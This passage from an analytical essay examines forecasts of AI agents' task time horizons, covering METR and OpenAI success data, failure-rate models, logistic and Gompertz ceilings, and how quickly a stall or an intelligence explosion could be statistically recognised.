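The reply to Naam is that success on real tasks is rising too, and the table allows a rough estimate of how fast. Suppose all the tasks in a row have the same length, near the middle of its range (2.8 hours for one row and 5.7 for the other), and METR's logistic curve passes through both points. The 50% horizon then rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months, compared with every 3.6 months on METR's suite. Over those seven months, the gap between the two 50% horizons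 would have widened by a factor of about 1.5, which supports Naam but is far from a stall. At five months per doubling, the horizon on real research would reach one work year in about four years.

The 80% horizon looks much worse, rising only from 13 to 16 minutes in the same calculation, because the agents improved most on the longer tasks and the curve became flatter. These figures are fragile because they lie far below the two-hour tasks where the data begin. If agents had succeeded at 33% of the longest tasks in October instead of 35%, the estimate would be 24 minutes. (Naam's estimate for OpenAI is also 16 minutes, but it includes a correction for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and for faulty tools, so the agreement is partly luck.) Someone watching the 80% horizon could report a near-stall while success on half-day tasks almost tripled.

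People also choose benchmark tasks and real tasks differently. METR notes that benchmark developers mostly make tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage within one or two years. Models may well improve faster on these tasks than on work in general. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI researchers gave agents more complex and longer-running work as the year went on. If the tasks within each row of the table also became harder, the percentages understate how much the agents improved.

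Researchers' rising spending on agents also suggests that they find agents more useful than before. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. This is weaker evidence than the success rates, because failed attempts also cost money.

### Do errors accumulate?

A simple argument suggests that long tasks are hard because they offer more chances to go wrong. Suppose an agent has the same small risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. To succeed, it has to get through every minute, so the chances multiply and its success rate on a task of length *t* is

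p = 0.5^(t/h)

where *h* is the 50% horizon. The philosopher Toby Ord observed in 2025 that this formula fits METR's data well, which gives each agent a half-life, like a radioactive substance. The length at which *p* is 0.8 is h × log 0.8 / log 0.5, or 0.32h. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours therefore has an 80% horizon of about 3.2 hours.

METR's logistic curve leads to a different formula, which METR (2026) gives in its March note on modelling assumptions:

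80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

With β at 0.86, the value worked out earlier for Claude Opus 4.5, the same agent has an 80% horizon of two hours. The two curves disagree far more about tasks longer than the horizon:

| Task length | Success with a constant failure rate | Success on METR's curve (β = 0.86) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 93% | 88% |
| 10 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 6% | 23% |
| 100 hours | 0.1% | 12% |

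A failure rate that stays constant throughout a task does not imply a stall, even though it makes long tasks seem very unlikely to succeed. Halving the failure rate doubles the horizon, whether the horizon is one hour or one year, so if the rate keeps halving at regular intervals, the horizon grows exponentially.

A ceiling appears only if training cannot remove some errors. Suppose the rate of execution errors halves with every doubling time, but the agent misjudges what a project needs once every 1,000 hours, however much training it gets. Even with perfect execution, its 50% horizon could not exceed 693 hours (1,000 × ln 2), or about four months of work. The horizon would follow a logistic curve that levels off at 693 hours.

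Ord has since dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) quotes his new conclusion that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". Other researchers had added an exponent κ to the half-life formula, making it 0.5^((t/h)^κ). When κ is 1, the failure rate is constant, and when κ is lower, the rate appears to fall over time. Hamilton, one of them, found κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. On tasks ten times as long as their own 50% horizon, these values imply success rates of 0.4% to 6% for the models and about 20% for people.

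If an agent's failure rate fell as it worked, long projects would be more achievable, because an agent that had got through the first week would probably get through the second. But a horizon curve cannot establish that the rate falls, because a mix of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose the chance of success halves with every hour of task length for half of all tasks, and with every ten hours for the rest, so that the failure rate within each task is constant. The average success rate is then 22% lower for two-hour tasks than for one-hour tasks, but only 7% lower for eleven-hour tasks than for ten-hour tasks, because nearly all the successes at those lengths come from easy tasks. An analyst who saw only the averages would wrongly conclude that agents become less likely to fail as they go along.

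Zhao proves that this problem is general. If β is at most 1, METR's curve could have come from tasks that each have a constant failure rate, or from tasks whose failure rate rises from start to finish. If β is below 1, it could also have come from tasks whose failure rate falls. β is at most 1 exactly when the 80% horizon is no more than a quarter of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so the condition holds. Measuring the curve more precisely would not show which kind of task produced it.

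Running the same task more than once helps show whether an agent's failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice at a five-hour task as once at a similar ten-hour task, because both require ten hours of work without failing. The ten-hour success is less likely if the rate rises during the task and more likely if it falls.

The same logic applies to four runs. If the failure rate were constant, the ordinary 50% horizon would be four times the task length at which all four runs succeed half of the time. In METR's public data, it is only about 2.3 or 2.4 times that length, according to an analysis by Merlet Echavarría that Zhao cites. Zhao's own tests on five frontier models from METR's original suite also reject a constant or falling average failure rate, given certain assumptions. On TH1.1, the result depends on how METR obtained the human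 times.

These results could mean that agents become more likely to fail as a task goes on. Zhao does not conclude this, because the same pattern would appear if agents lacked the ability to do some tasks, whatever their length. An analysis by Nguyen and Fithian supports this second explanation. In 83% of cases, an agent's repeated runs at a task all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Random mistakes would ruin only some of the runs, so a task that an agent fails every time probably requires something the agent cannot do. Some of the agreement may come from technical faults shared by runs that METR launched together, which is why Zhao also compared runs from different batches.

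### Do ten-day tasks require many new skills?

Forecasters who expect growth to speed up think that longer tasks require few new skills. An engineer who can work alone for one day needs only a few more skills to work alone for ten, such as keeping track of a plan, noticing when it has failed, and recovering. Agents needed more new skills to go from one-minute to ten-minute tasks, such as using tools, reading error messages and correcting mistakes. If each doubling of task length requires fewer new skills than the one before, later doublings should be easier. An agent that had learned the last of these skills could then do projects of almost any length.

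OpenAI's figures offer some support. In March, agents succeeded at four-to-eight-hour tasks only 57% as often as at two-to-four-hour tasks. By October they succeeded 76% as often, so the extra length reduced their success less. Hamilton's low exponent for people also fits, since it means that human success falls off slowly as tasks get longer. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price did not correlate with a model's success rate, although more expensive jobs should take more hours. METR has no explanation for this result, but it is another sign that length is not always what makes a task hard.

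The argument is weaker as a prediction about the next few doublings. Fithian found that difficulty barely changes as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes, so the doublings just after 30 minutes were harder than those just before, whereas the argument implies they should have been easier. METR's trend has accelerated since 2024, and easier doublings could explain this, but so could the growth of reinforcement learning and AI's help with research, equally well.

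Even if longer tasks require few new skills, they may still stop an agent, because an agent that lacks just one necessary skill fails. The skills that a ten-day project requires beyond those for a one-day task are also mostly ones that training can't give quick feedback on. Engineers find the step from one day to ten easy partly because they have spent years watching projects succeed and fail, and a model would need some substitute for that slow feedback.

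The case for a barrier in coding is therefore strongest for long projects with unclear goals, and weak where the goals are fixed and the result is testable. Agents need very little judgement to rewrite a large program so that it passes the old program's tests, even if the work would take people a year. Deciding which program to write takes more judgement. The delay to the Automated Coder from such a barrier depends on how much of that deciding engineers do, since the company would keep its managers and researchers.

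### Early signs on each side

If longer tasks require few new skills, the success rates in OpenAI's two rows should keep converging, and agents should do nearly as well on tasks of several days as on tasks of several hours. This convergence would be visible in real work before anyone could confirm a faster doubling time. If the ratio of the longer-task success rate to the shorter-task rate stopped rising before it reached 1, or began to fall, that would be evidence against the argument, unless researchers had started giving agents harder work.

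Errors that training cannot remove would cause a growing share of failures as other errors became rarer. In the example with a ceiling of 693 hours, misjudgements would cause about 6% of failures when the horizon is 40 hours and half of them when it reaches 347 hours. By then, growth would have slowed to half its old rate. At the November pace, more than a year would pass between those two points, and a company that sorted a few hundred failures by cause for each new model could see the share rise during that time. It would also have to check that misjudgements per hour of work were not falling, because their share rises whenever agents improve faster at execution than at judgement.

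An agent can fail a long task because it makes a slip or because it lacks a skill, and the two problems need different remedies. Repeated runs help to tell them apart. If an agent succeeds at a long task on some runs and fails on others, it has the skills, and better reliability should extend its horizon. A growing group of long tasks that every new model fails on every run would be more worrying. Zhao calls for an experiment in which agents attempt the same task at several lengths, which would show whether length itself causes the failures.

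If poor judgement holds agents back, they should improve faster on work that a computer can check than on work that it cannot. Time horizons would keep rising while METR's staff still found AI-designed evaluations useless, models still graded arguments worse than people, and researchers still did the planning themselves. METR's main curve might show no slowdown, since even TH2 covers little of the work that a computer cannot check. Outsiders would have to rely on small experiments with human judges, and METR ran its published ones only recently, so there are almost no earlier results to compare with the next one.

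## Would a coming plateau show in the trend before it arrived?

METR's trend covers a much longer period than any experiment on judgement. It runs from GPT-2, which had a horizon of two seconds in 2019, to a horizon of a work week in November 2026. If horizons were heading for a plateau, the trend might bend before it flattened, and anyone could see the bend in the published numbers. How early the bend appeared would depend on the shape of the curve.

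### The logistic curve

People who expect a plateau usually draw a logistic curve. If *L* is the ceiling and t₀ the date at which the horizon reaches half of it, the curve is

h = L / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Differentiating gives

dh/dt = r × h × e^(−r(t − t₀)) / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

The fraction at the end equals 1 − h/L. Dividing both sides by *h* therefore gives the growth rate:

growth rate of h = r(1 − h/L)

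When the horizon is far below the ceiling, the bracket is almost 1 and the horizon grows almost exponentially, at a rate close to *r*. As the horizon rises, its growth rate falls below *r* in proportion to the share of the ceiling it has reached.

The early part of the curve contains almost no information about the ceiling. Long before t₀, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the curve is approximately

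h ≈ L × e^(−r × t₀) × e^(rt)

The ceiling *L* and t₀ affect the early curve only in combination. If the ceiling is twice as high and t₀ comes one doubling time later, the early curve is the same. Early data therefore fit a ceiling of one work year about as well as a ceiling of a hundred work years.

Suppose the early doubling time is four months, which makes *r* about 2.08 a year (ln 2 divided by a third of a year), and the ceiling is one work year, or 2,000 hours. Starting from a horizon of 40 hours, the curve runs as follows:

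| Horizon | Share of ceiling | Growth below early rate | Doubling time | Months from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 hours | 1/16 | 6% | 4.3 months | 7 |
| 250 hours | 1/8 | 12.5% | 4.6 months | 11 |
| 500 hours | 1/4 | 25% | 5.3 months | 16 |
| 1,000 hours | 1/2 | 50% | 8 months | 22 |

The horizon falls short of the old exponential by the same percentages. At 125 hours, the exponential would have reached 133. Nobody could notice that gap, which is smaller than METR's revision of its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5. At a quarter of the ceiling, the doubling time is a third longer than at the start. That is somewhat more than the change of about a fifth when METR switched task suites in January 2026, so people might begin to suspect a slowdown at this point, before allowing for noise in the measurements.

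Growth has halved about six months later, and the horizon comes within 10% of the ceiling about a year after that. If progress follows a logistic curve, forecasters therefore get some warning of the plateau, but much less of the slowdown before it.

### Why METR did not estimate a ceiling

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues considered fitting a logistic curve to their trend but decided against it. They had only 12 frontier models from six years, and an exponential with two parameters, a starting level and a growth rate, already explained at least 96% of the variation. A third parameter for the ceiling would probably have fitted noise. They called it "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau", because the early part of a logistic curve looks so much like an exponential and horizons showed no sign of levelling off.

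A coming acceleration can be as hard to see in the trend as a coming plateau. In a double exponential, the growth rate itself grows, but if it grows slowly enough, the curve is indistinguishable from an ordinary exponential over a few years. A good exponential fit is therefore poor evidence against either a later plateau or a later acceleration.

Kwa and colleagues discussed what might change the trend rather than estimating such curves. They expected limits on compute to slow it somewhat, and AI's help with research to speed it up once horizons reached tens of hours. METR's estimates are now in that range. If the two effects cancelled out, the trend would show neither.

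METR has tested many more models since 2025, but the problem remains. More points on the early part of a logistic curve make the estimate of the growth rate *r* more precise but do little to improve the estimate of the ceiling *L*. Improving that estimate much requires points from the part where growth is already falling.

### Ceilings that come without warning, or with plenty

An abrupt ceiling would not show in the trend beforehand. If the horizon doubled every four months until it reached 2,000 hours and then stopped, every measurement before the stop would match an exponential with no ceiling, so better measurements would not help. Something like this could happen if companies agreed to stop training more capable models, in which case the warning would have to come from their negotiations. It could also happen if every task above a certain length required the same skill that agents lacked,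 and then the warning would have to come from the agents' failures.

A Gompertz curve, named after the nineteenth-century actuary Benjamin Gompertz, slows down long before it reaches its ceiling. Its growth rate is

growth rate of h = k × ln(L/h)

The logarithm of L/h is proportional to the number of doublings left between the current horizon h and the ceiling L, so each doubling reduces the growth rate by the same amount. Horizons might follow such a curve if each doubling of task length required more new skills than the one before, whereas forecasters of accelerating growth assume it requires fewer.

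There are 5.6 doublings between 40 hours and 2,000, so the first of them costs a Gompertz curve 18% of its growth rate. The table compares the doubling times of the three shapes, in months, when all have the same ceiling and start at or very near four months:

| Horizon | Abrupt ceiling | Logistic | Gompertz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 4 | 4.1 | 4 |
| 125 hours | 4 | 4.3 | 5.6 |
| 250 hours | 4 | 4.6 | 7.5 |
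| 500 hours | 4 | 5.3 | 11.3 |
| 1,000 hours | 4 | 8 | 22.6 |

If horizons followed the Gompertz curve, growth would be 25% slower after six or seven months, at a horizon of about 106 hours. On the logistic curve, the same slowdown would take 16 months, and the horizon would by then be 500 hours.

An early slowdown would still not show where the ceiling is, because the estimate depends on which curve one assumes. The Gompertz curve in the table grows 18% more slowly at 80 hours than at 40, and its ceiling is 2,000 hours (a full work year). A logistic curve with the same growth rates at both points has its ceiling at about 266 hours (less than seven work weeks). Someone who had seen only the doubling from 40 to 80 hours could not tell the two curves apart. A slowdown in compute could also reduce growth by 18% without any ceiling being near.

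Plotting the growth rate against the logarithm of the horizon would help distinguish a Gompertz curve from a logistic one. The Gompertz curve becomes a straight line that falls to zero at the ceiling, while the logistic curve stays nearly flat and drops at the end. But this would take accurate growth rates over several doublings, and by then the slowdown would be well under way.

### Hours and logarithms

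A logistic curve can seem to bend at very different times depending on the chart's scale. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances are equal multiples, the slope is the growth rate, which falls from the beginning, although at first too little for anyone to see. On a scale in hours, the slope is the number of hours added each month, which is the growth rate times the horizon. That number keeps rising until the horizon reaches half the ceiling, because until then the horizon grows faster than the growth rate falls.

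With a ceiling of 2,000 hours, the logistic curve adds 65 hours a month when the horizon is 500 hours and 87 when it is 1,000. Over the six months between those points, the percentage growth rate falls by a third, but a chart of the horizon in hours gets steeper, which a reader could easily take as evidence of acceleration. The Gompertz curve is even more misleading, because it is steepest in hours at about 37% of the ceiling, or 736 hours, when its percentage growth rate is already almost three quarters lower than it was at 40 hours.

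Waiting for an inflection point on a chart in hours therefore means waiting too long. A logarithmic chart has no inflection point, since both curves bend the same way throughout. *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions* (2026) warns against a related confusion in the study of new technologies, treating cumulative stocks and annual additions as interchangeable. When the stock follows an S-curve, additions peak at its inflection point, so a record year for additions can be the last year before they decline.

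The scale also affects how much each model influences a fitted curve. A 10% error in the time horizon is 21 seconds for GPT-4 and 32 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The usual fitting method squares the errors, so the second counts more than 8,000 times as much as the first. A curve fitted to the horizons themselves therefore depends almost entirely on the newest models. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid this way. METR instead fits the logarithms of the horizons, which gives equal weight to equal percentage errors.

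### When one technique takes over from another

Neither a logistic nor a Gompertz curve can describe METR's whole record, because the doubling time on both curves can only lengthen, and in the record it shortened from about seven months to less than four. Growth can speed up over a succession of S-curves, however, because each new technique can add its own burst of growth.

Ge and colleagues divide a model's capability into the quality of the base model and the quality of its reasoning, and multiply the two. The base model improved as companies used more data and larger models. Reasoning improved from 2024, when OpenAI released o1, the first of the reasoning models. Each part follows its own S-curve. The theorem in their paper extends this idea to *k* techniques:

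f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

Here *x* is time, σ is the S-shaped function from METR's formula, and α, which must be at least 2, is the time between one technique's inflection point and the next. Ge and colleagues prove that the product goes through three phases:

- Until *x* = 0, before the first inflection point, all *k* techniques are growing exponentially, and the product grows *k* times as fast as a single one.
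- Between the first and last inflection points, the product keeps growing, but more slowly each time a technique levels off. Its growth rate is roughly k − x/α, which falls steadily towards zero.
- After the last inflection point, the product is at least a quarter of its maximum, so at most two doublings remain.

When several techniques level off one after another, capability can keep growing long after the first has done so, but growth slows along the way and stops soon after the last one levels off.

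A fixed set of techniques would give more warning of a plateau than a single logistic curve. With two techniques at the smallest spacing the theorem allows, and a product that starts with a doubling time of four months, growth takes about 16 months to go from 25% below its early rate to 50% below. On the logistic curve, the same decline takes six months. With more techniques, it takes longer than 16 months.

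But the theorem assumes that every technique contributes from the start, and a technique that nobody has invented contributes nothing. The model that Ge and colleagues fit to data allows for this. It multiplies base capability by one plus a reasoning term, which is zero for models without reasoning, so a technique does not affect the horizon until it arrives.

Suppose a new technique arrives every year, and each eventually multiplies the horizon by eight. The horizon then doubles every four months on average, with faster and slower stretches. If the next technique doesn't arrive, growth fades as the latest one levels off, but at first this looks like any earlier slow stretch. OpenAI's best horizon less than doubled in the fourteen months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that period would have looked the same whether or not reasoning models were about to follow.

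The trend thus reflects techniques that companies have already used, but whether it continues depends on the next one. Ge and colleagues agree, arguing that exponential growth will end if breakthroughs stop. They leave it to people who know the field to judge whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning is likely. Someone inside an AI company, who sees experiments months before release, is much better placed to judge that than someone studying the published horizons.

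The result also depends on the assumption that the techniques' effects multiply. A technique that adds ten hours doubles a ten-hour horizon but barely changes one of 1,000 hours. If the effects added instead, each technique would have to contribute more hours than all earlier ones combined to double the horizon again. Ge and colleagues find multiplication realistic because reasoning needs a strong base model, but they concede that nobody has yet validated the assumption. Their theorem also requires all techniques to be equally steep and evenly spaced, and there is no reason to expect that of real inventions.

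### What forecasters of epidemics and new products found

Epidemiologists face a similar problem, even though they have far more data. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted a model to the daily number of active COVID-19 cases in Spain up to 29 March 2020, about two weeks after the lockdown began. Growth was already slowing, but the model gave only a 26% chance that cases would peak under the measures then in force, and a 74% chance that they would keep growing, but more slowly. Cases peaked around 18 April. Spain had tightened the lockdown on 30 March, which may have helped, so the forecast was not necessarily wrong.

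In their model, a lockdown replaces one exponential with another, which shrinks if the lockdown is strong enough and still grows if it is too weak. The curve bends in both cases. In one simulated epidemic, the parameters imply that cases double every 1.7 days at first and eventually about once a month, so the lockdown never brings them to a peak. Similarly, a bend in the time-horizon trend could lead to a ceiling or to a slower exponential, such as threefold growth a year instead of tenfold.

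Castro and colleagues also tried simulated data with no errors. Data from the growth phase still fit a wide range of future paths, because small differences in the estimated parameters multiply over time. Adding more data did not always narrow the range. Even perfect measurements of agents' horizons would therefore not be enough to predict a plateau.

Marketing researchers often use the Bass model to estimate how many people will eventually buy a new product. The model is an S-curve in which some people adopt a product on their own and others imitate them. *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* found that the estimated ceiling was often close to the number of adopters so far. Across twelve innovations, this estimate rose by about 5% for every 10% rise in actual adoption. The same upward drift appeared in simulated data that followed the Bass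 model exactly, so a wrong choice of curve could not be the only cause. The data contained too little information to estimate so many quantities, and under realistic conditions the ceiling could come out 20% too low. Making the model more flexible made the drift worse.

Wagenvoort (2026), an Oxford thesis motivated by forecasts that kept underestimating clean energy, also finds that standard methods tend to underestimate the ceilings of S-curves. If the same bias applies to time horizons, an analyst who fits an S-curve in any year will tend to find a ceiling not far above the newest model's time horizon. The method is therefore prone to false alarms, and a fitted ceiling is less reliable if it has risen with every new model.

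Estimates of a logistic curve's ceiling become much better around the inflection point, where the curve reaches half its ceiling. *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* gives a rule of thumb based on some 35,000 fits to simulated data: if the data cover at least half of the curve's range and each point is accurate to within 10%, the error in the ceiling will be less than 20%, with 90% confidence. By then the percentage growth rate has already halved, so this accuracy comes too late to predict the slowdown. METR's estimates for individual models are also uncertain by much more than 10%.

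The 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto shows how estimates of a plateau settle. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* dates the turning point of the second phase to 24 May. A fit to the data up to the following day put the maximum at 223 cases, with a range of 200 to 247. Four days later the estimate was 271, and by 6 June it had settled at 249, just outside the first range. An earlier wave had levelled off in March before cases rose again in late April. A forecaster who correctly identified that first plateau would still have been wrong about the outbreak, much as someone who correctly saw base models levelling off could have missed the effect of reasoning.

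Outside knowledge can make up for some of the data missing from a curve. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, a study of Zika in Brazil in 2015 and 2016, found that estimates of the epidemic's final size converged only when the data extended slightly past the turning point. Assuming a date for the turning point could improve the estimates. Mosquitoes spread Zika, and their numbers fall to a low level from May each year, so new infections would probably start to decline before then. The closer the assumed date was to the real one, the closer the estimated size came to the figure from the full data.

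The nearest equivalent to the mosquito season in AI is the construction schedule for data centres. Forecasters can use it to date a slowdown in compute two to three years ahead, but not to estimate the level at which AI progress would stop. Forecasters of epidemics and product sales can at least start from the total number of people or households as an upper limit. Nobody knows of a comparable limit on the length of tasks that an AI agent could learn to complete.

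## How soon could a stall be recognised once it had begun?

To recognise a stall after it has begun, an analyst compares two slopes on a logarithmic chart, where the slope is the number of doublings a year. The analyst fits one line to models released before the suspected stall and another to those released after it, then tests whether the second slope is lower by more than chance would explain.

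A stall takes longer to recognise when individual models scatter widely around the trend and when companies release few frontier models each year. A complete stop can be recognised sooner than a mild slowdown, because new models fall below the old trend faster.

### How uncertain one horizon is

Lee reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 66 hours. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was roughly 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spans 3.6 doublings, which is more than a year of progress at three doublings a year. A single new measurement can therefore provide almost no evidence of a slowdown.

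The intervals are so wide partly because the suite had few very long tasks and METR had to guess the human times for many of them, as Cotra explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR's Joel Becker told Lee that one task more or less could have changed an estimate of about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

METR computes these intervals by bootstrapping. A program draws a random sample of task families from the suite, with repeats allowed, then samples tasks within those families and attempts at those tasks. It does this many times, recalculating the horizon each time, and the interval covers the middle 95% of the results. The interval shows how different the horizon might have been if METR had chosen other tasks. In its March note on modelling assumptions, METR calls the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

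Adding long tasks makes the intervals narrower. On the original suite, which had 14 tasks of eight hours or more, METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 an interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. On TH1.1, which has 31 such tasks, the interval for the same model was 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes.

### Errors that models share

Much of this uncertainty does not affect the slope. If METR had happened to choose tasks that AI finds easy for their length, making every horizon 50% too long, every point on a logarithmic chart would be higher by the same distance and the slope would be the same. A stall is slow to recognise because of independent errors, which change the slope by raising one model's horizon and lowering the next one's.

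The difference between successive models may be real even though their intervals usually overlap. METR runs the bootstrap separately for each model, so each interval includes errors common to both models, which cancel out when the two are compared. This is why ErnestScribbler found the doubling time much more certain than the horizons.

A shared error does change the slope if it grows with task length. ErnestScribbler raises one possibility he could not test, that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger programmers, which would make the recorded times for long tasks too short. If that bias grew steadily with length, it would reduce the old and new slopes in the same proportion, so their ratio would still be right. It would look like a stall only if it began at the task lengths the newest models had just reached.

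The error in a horizon estimate can also differ between models tested on the same tasks. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 12 hours to about 7. The drop came almost entirely from a handful of machine-learning research tasks at which this model was unusually good. METR saw no evidence of cheating and took the result as an example of how much a few tasks can affect an estimate.

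Changing the task suite turns an error shared by all models into one that differs between them. With TH1.1, the original GPT-4's estimated horizon fell by 35% and GPT-5's rose by 55%, which steepened the trend since 2023 from 2.2 to 2.8 doublings a year. Analysts need results for old and new models from the same suite to avoid mistaking such a change for a stall or an acceleration.

METR might also reduce the independent errors without adding tasks, by estimating one β (the steepness of the success curve) for all models instead of its usual separate β for each. A version with a shared β better predicted results on task families left out of the fit, which suggests that the separate estimates add noise.

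### An illustrative calculation

Suppose the old trend was exactly three doublings a year and each model's measured horizon scatters independently around it with a standard deviation of 0.6 doublings, or a factor of about 1.5. These numbers are illustrative, but the scatter is plausible. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5, and its horizon was about half a doubling longer than this trend would predict.

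If *n* models come out at even intervals over the *T* years after the stall begins, the standard error of the new slope is

0.6 / (T × √(n(n + 1) / (12(n − 1))))

Four models over six months give a standard error of 1.6 doublings a year. A full stop reduces the slope by 3, so it would on average appear as a gap of 3/1.6, or about 1.9 standard errors. The table gives the gaps at later dates, in standard errors, with eight models a year:

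| Time since stall began | Models | Full stop | Growth halved | Growth down by a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 9 months | 6 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 12 months | 8 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 18 months | 12 | 8.2 | 4.1 | 2.0 |

If a stall counts as recognised once the departure from the old trend reaches two standard errors, it would take a little over six months to recognise a full stop, about 11 months to recognise a halving of the pace of progress, and about a year and a half to recognise a slowdown of a quarter. The evidence grows faster than the number of models because later models fall further below the old trend.

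Scatter matters more than the number of models. If the scatter were twice as large, recognising a halving would take about 18 months instead of 11. With half as many models, or four a year, it would take about 13 months. Four a year may be closer to reality, since METR based its TH1.1 trend on 11 record-setting models from a little under three years. A chart of record-setters would be unsuitable for recognising a full stop, because it would get no new points after the stop. Analysts would have to include each company's best new model, whether or not it beat the record.

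The old slope is uncertain too. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, or 3.4 to 2.3 doublings a year. Including that uncertainty reduces the gap one year after the slope halves from 2.3 standard errors to 2.1. This slightly overstates the effect for comparisons on a single task suite, because METR's interval reflects how the estimate might vary with a new set of tasks.

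### How long it took to recognise an acceleration

METR's assessment of Anthropic tested a real change of slope, though it was an acceleration and on a different measure. The interval for the ratio of the new slope to the old, 1.5 to 2.8, is well above 1, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the change. METR published this result 13 months after the date from which it measured the change.

Data from unreleased models made the change easier to recognise. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi, 2026) says that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that there was only a one-off jump at Claude Mythos. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (80,000 Hours, 2026) reports that METR's data included three internal models that were better than any public one, and these made a single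 jump much less plausible.

Insiders would probably have a similar advantage in a stall, since they would see disappointing models before outsiders noticed a gap between releases. But they may take time to accept the evidence. METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to thezvi, even though its members follow AI progress more closely than almost anyone.

### Late alarms and false alarms

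An analyst watching the trend has to choose how large a gap should count as a stall. A low threshold raises the alarm earlier but also does so more often when nothing has changed. The table shows this trade-off for the illustrative trend, assuming normally distributed errors:

| Threshold | False-alarm rate per test | Chance of recognising a full stop after 6 months | Chance of recognising a halving after 12 months |
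|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard error | 16% | 81% | 91% |
| 2 standard errors | 2.3% | 45% | 62% |
| 3 standard errors | 0.1% | 13% | 25% |

An alarm's reliability also depends on how common stalls are. Suppose that at each six-month check there is a 10% chance that growth stopped completely six months earlier, and a 90% chance that nothing has changed. With a threshold of one standard error, only 36% of alarms would be real. A threshold of two standard errors would raise that to 69%, but the analyst would miss more than half of the stops at that check.

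A low threshold could easily cause a false alarm, as OpenAI's pause between GPT-4 and GPT-4o shows. The slope of the three horizons from those fourteen months is about 1.6 standard errors below a trend of one doubling every seven months, assuming the same scatter of 0.6 doublings. An analyst using a threshold of 1.5 would have announced a stall in May 2024, just before growth sped up.

The false-alarm rates in the table are for a single test, but anyone watching for a stall will test repeatedly. With a threshold of two standard errors and a fresh six months of data each time, ten tests over five years have a 21% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Testing after every release raises the risk further, though by less than if the tests were independent, because they reuse much of the same data. The risk also rises with the number of people testing: if twenty analysts each tested an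 independent measure once, there would be a 37% chance that at least one would wrongly report a stall.

Choosing the start of the stall by looking at the chart also increases false alarms, because the analyst has in effect tried many dates and kept the one with the sharpest bend.

Raising the threshold to about 2.8 standard errors would keep the total risk of a false alarm over ten separate tests at 2.3%. A full stop would then take about eight months, rather than six, to have an even chance of being recognised, and a halving would take 14 months rather than 11.

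Evidence about the cause can shorten that delay. If construction plans show that compute growth will slow in a particular quarter, an analyst can take the stall's start date from the plans instead of inferring it from the chart. They can then measure how far each new model falls below the old trend, instead of estimating both the level and slope of a new line. If they know the old trend exactly, a full stop appears as a gap of 3.1 standard errors after six months, compared with 1.9 without the date.

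### The limits of detecting an intelligence explosion

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) studies the opposite problem of how soon an observer could recognise an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own development so much that years of progress take months.

In their model, progress consists of separate ideas that arrive at random times, each multiplying AI capability by 1 + h. The rate at which ideas arrive is proportional to capability raised to a power ε. If ε is zero, ideas keep arriving at the same average rate and capability grows exponentially. If ε is positive, every idea makes the next one arrive sooner on average, and in the model capability becomes infinite at a finite date. Each idea multiplies the arrival rate by e^ℓ, where

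ℓ = ε × log(1 + h)

The observer records the waiting times between ideas and decides once, after *n* ideas, whether the rate has been constant or rising. Li and colleagues prove that, when ℓ is small, the number of ideas the observer needs is approximately

n = (12z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3)

Here *z* depends on the error rate that the observer accepts. For an error rate of 5%, *z* is 1.645 and the formula becomes about 3.2 × ℓ^(−2/3). After *k* ideas, the logarithm of the rate has risen by kℓ, and the evidence in the next waiting time is proportional to the square of that rise. The total evidence over *n* ideas is therefore proportional to ℓ²n³, and it has to reach a fixed amount. Under this relationship, which is the paper's cube-root law, the observer needs four times as many ideas if ℓ is eight times smaller.

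Li and colleagues illustrate the law with ε at 0.39 and capability initially doubling about every 4.5 months:

| Gain from each idea | Ideas needed | Average time until decision | Average time left before the explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| 100% | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |

They stress that these are illustrations, not forecasts. If progress comes in many small steps, the observer can recognise the acceleration with most of the time still left, but if it comes in a few large ones, the observer recognises it almost too late.

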